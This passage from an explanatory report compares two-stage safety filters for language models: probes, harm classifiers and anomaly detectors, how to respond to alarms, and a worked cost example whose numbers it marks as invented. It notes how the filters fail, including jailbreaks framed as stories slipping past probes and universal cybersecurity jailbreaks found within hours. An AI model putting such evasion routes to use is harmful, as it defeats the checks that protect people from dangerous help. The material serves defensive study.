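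Kramár and colleagues found that widening the band beyond a certain point increased the error, because more prompts went to the language model and it began to overrule correct decisions by the probe. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a similar design whose first stage runs on an ordinary processor, and warns that the band must suit the threshold. If a classifier flags anything above 0.15, a margin of 0.05 sends on only borderline cases, but a margin of 0.15 sends on everything from 0 to 0.30, and handling those cases takes up most of the processing time.

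A more basic weakness is that the first stage can be confidently wrong. When Gemini rewrote attack requests as parts of stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. If the probe scores such a prompt below τ₁, the better model never checks it. An anomaly detector could help by sending unfamiliar prompts to that model even when the probe scores them below τ₁. This appears to be the most promising use for an anomaly detector, but these studies did not test it.

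Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also use a first stage, a probe, that only sends exchanges on for a closer look. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without causing many refusals. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged for refusal about one in every 110 exchanges that the probe sent on. Cunningham and colleagues scored these exchanges with a weighted sum, using weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the larger classifier. Both scores estimate harm, so combining them is simpler than combining a harm score with an anomaly score.

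The first stage has to be very cheap to save much money. In an earlier version without probes, only about 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier, but the small classifier that checked everything accounted for about 77% of the cost.

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for OpenAI's two-stage filter, in which a language model trained to reason about safety examines conversations on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and decides whether to block the reply. On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones the institute reported, though the institute expected to find more. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had given the newer GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same safeguards.

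*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested combinations of defences applied at different stages of processing a request. More complex combinations generally stopped more attacks, but they slightly reduced usefulness and added some delay.

### What to do after an alarm

The Google, Anthropic and OpenAI systems use harm classifiers at both stages, so a flag is evidence of a dangerous subject or request. An anomaly alarm is much weaker evidence, so the response to it should usually be milder.

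Blocking is the fastest response, but every false alarm denies a harmless user an answer. To reduce this harm, OpenAI's system pauses the reply when a classifier on GPT-5.6 Sol's activations detects a possible problem, and a separate check decides whether to block it. Users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, and vetted researchers can apply for looser limits. Accounts that repeatedly trigger alarms may face manual review or lose access.

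Another option is to ask the user. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), if a monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. Software that uses the model directly doesn't offer this review, so the task stops. OpenAI admits that these checks may interrupt legitimate work, including some not directly related to cybersecurity.

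Asking the user about an unusual input works best when the user is the likely victim. If an email contains a strange instruction, the assistant can ask the user whether to follow it. But someone trying to build a weapon can lie about their purpose, so when the prompt itself seems harmful, asking mainly helps honest people clarify what they meant.

To compare the options, suppose an assistant receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Of these, 900 are familiar kinds of harm and 100 are new. All the numbers in this example are invented:

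- A strong classifier costs 100 units per prompt. It catches 95% of familiar harms and 60% of new ones, and would wrongly block 1,000 harmless prompts if it checked all traffic.
- A cheap classifier costs 1 unit. It sends on 880 familiar harms, 50 new ones and 50,000 harmless prompts.
- An anomaly detector also costs 1 unit and checks whatever the cheap classifier passes. It flags 30 more new harms and 30,000 more harmless prompts.

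If the strong classifier wrongly blocks 500 of the 50,000 harmless prompts and 100 of the 30,000, the results are:

| Design | Harmful prompts blocked | New harms among them | Harmless prompts blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier checks everything | 915 | 60 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Cheap classifier, then strong classifier | 866 | 30 | 500 | 6% |
| Same, with anomaly alarms also sent to the strong classifier | 884 | 48 | 600 | 10% |
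| Same, but blocking every anomaly alarm | 896 | 60 | 30,500 | 7% |

The first stage cuts the cost by 94% and halves the false alarms, but it also halves the number of new harms caught. Sending the prompts the anomaly detector flags to the strong classifier recovers more than half of that loss for a modest extra cost. Blocking those prompts outright would stop another 12 harmful prompts, but also nearly 30,000 more harmless ones.

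The example probably overstates the anomaly detector's benefit. It assumes that the strong classifier does equally well on all new harms, but prompts that get past a weaker classifier are likely to get past a stronger one more often than average. The detector would then flag harmful prompts that the weaker classifier missed, but the strong classifier would let many of them through.

Human reviewers could catch some of these, but reviewing all 30,000 daily anomaly alarms at a minute each would take 500 hours. Reviewing only the 500 strangest prompts that the strong classifier passed would take about eight hours. Harmless prompts could go into the reference corpus after the checks described above, and harmful ones could become training examples for both classifiers.
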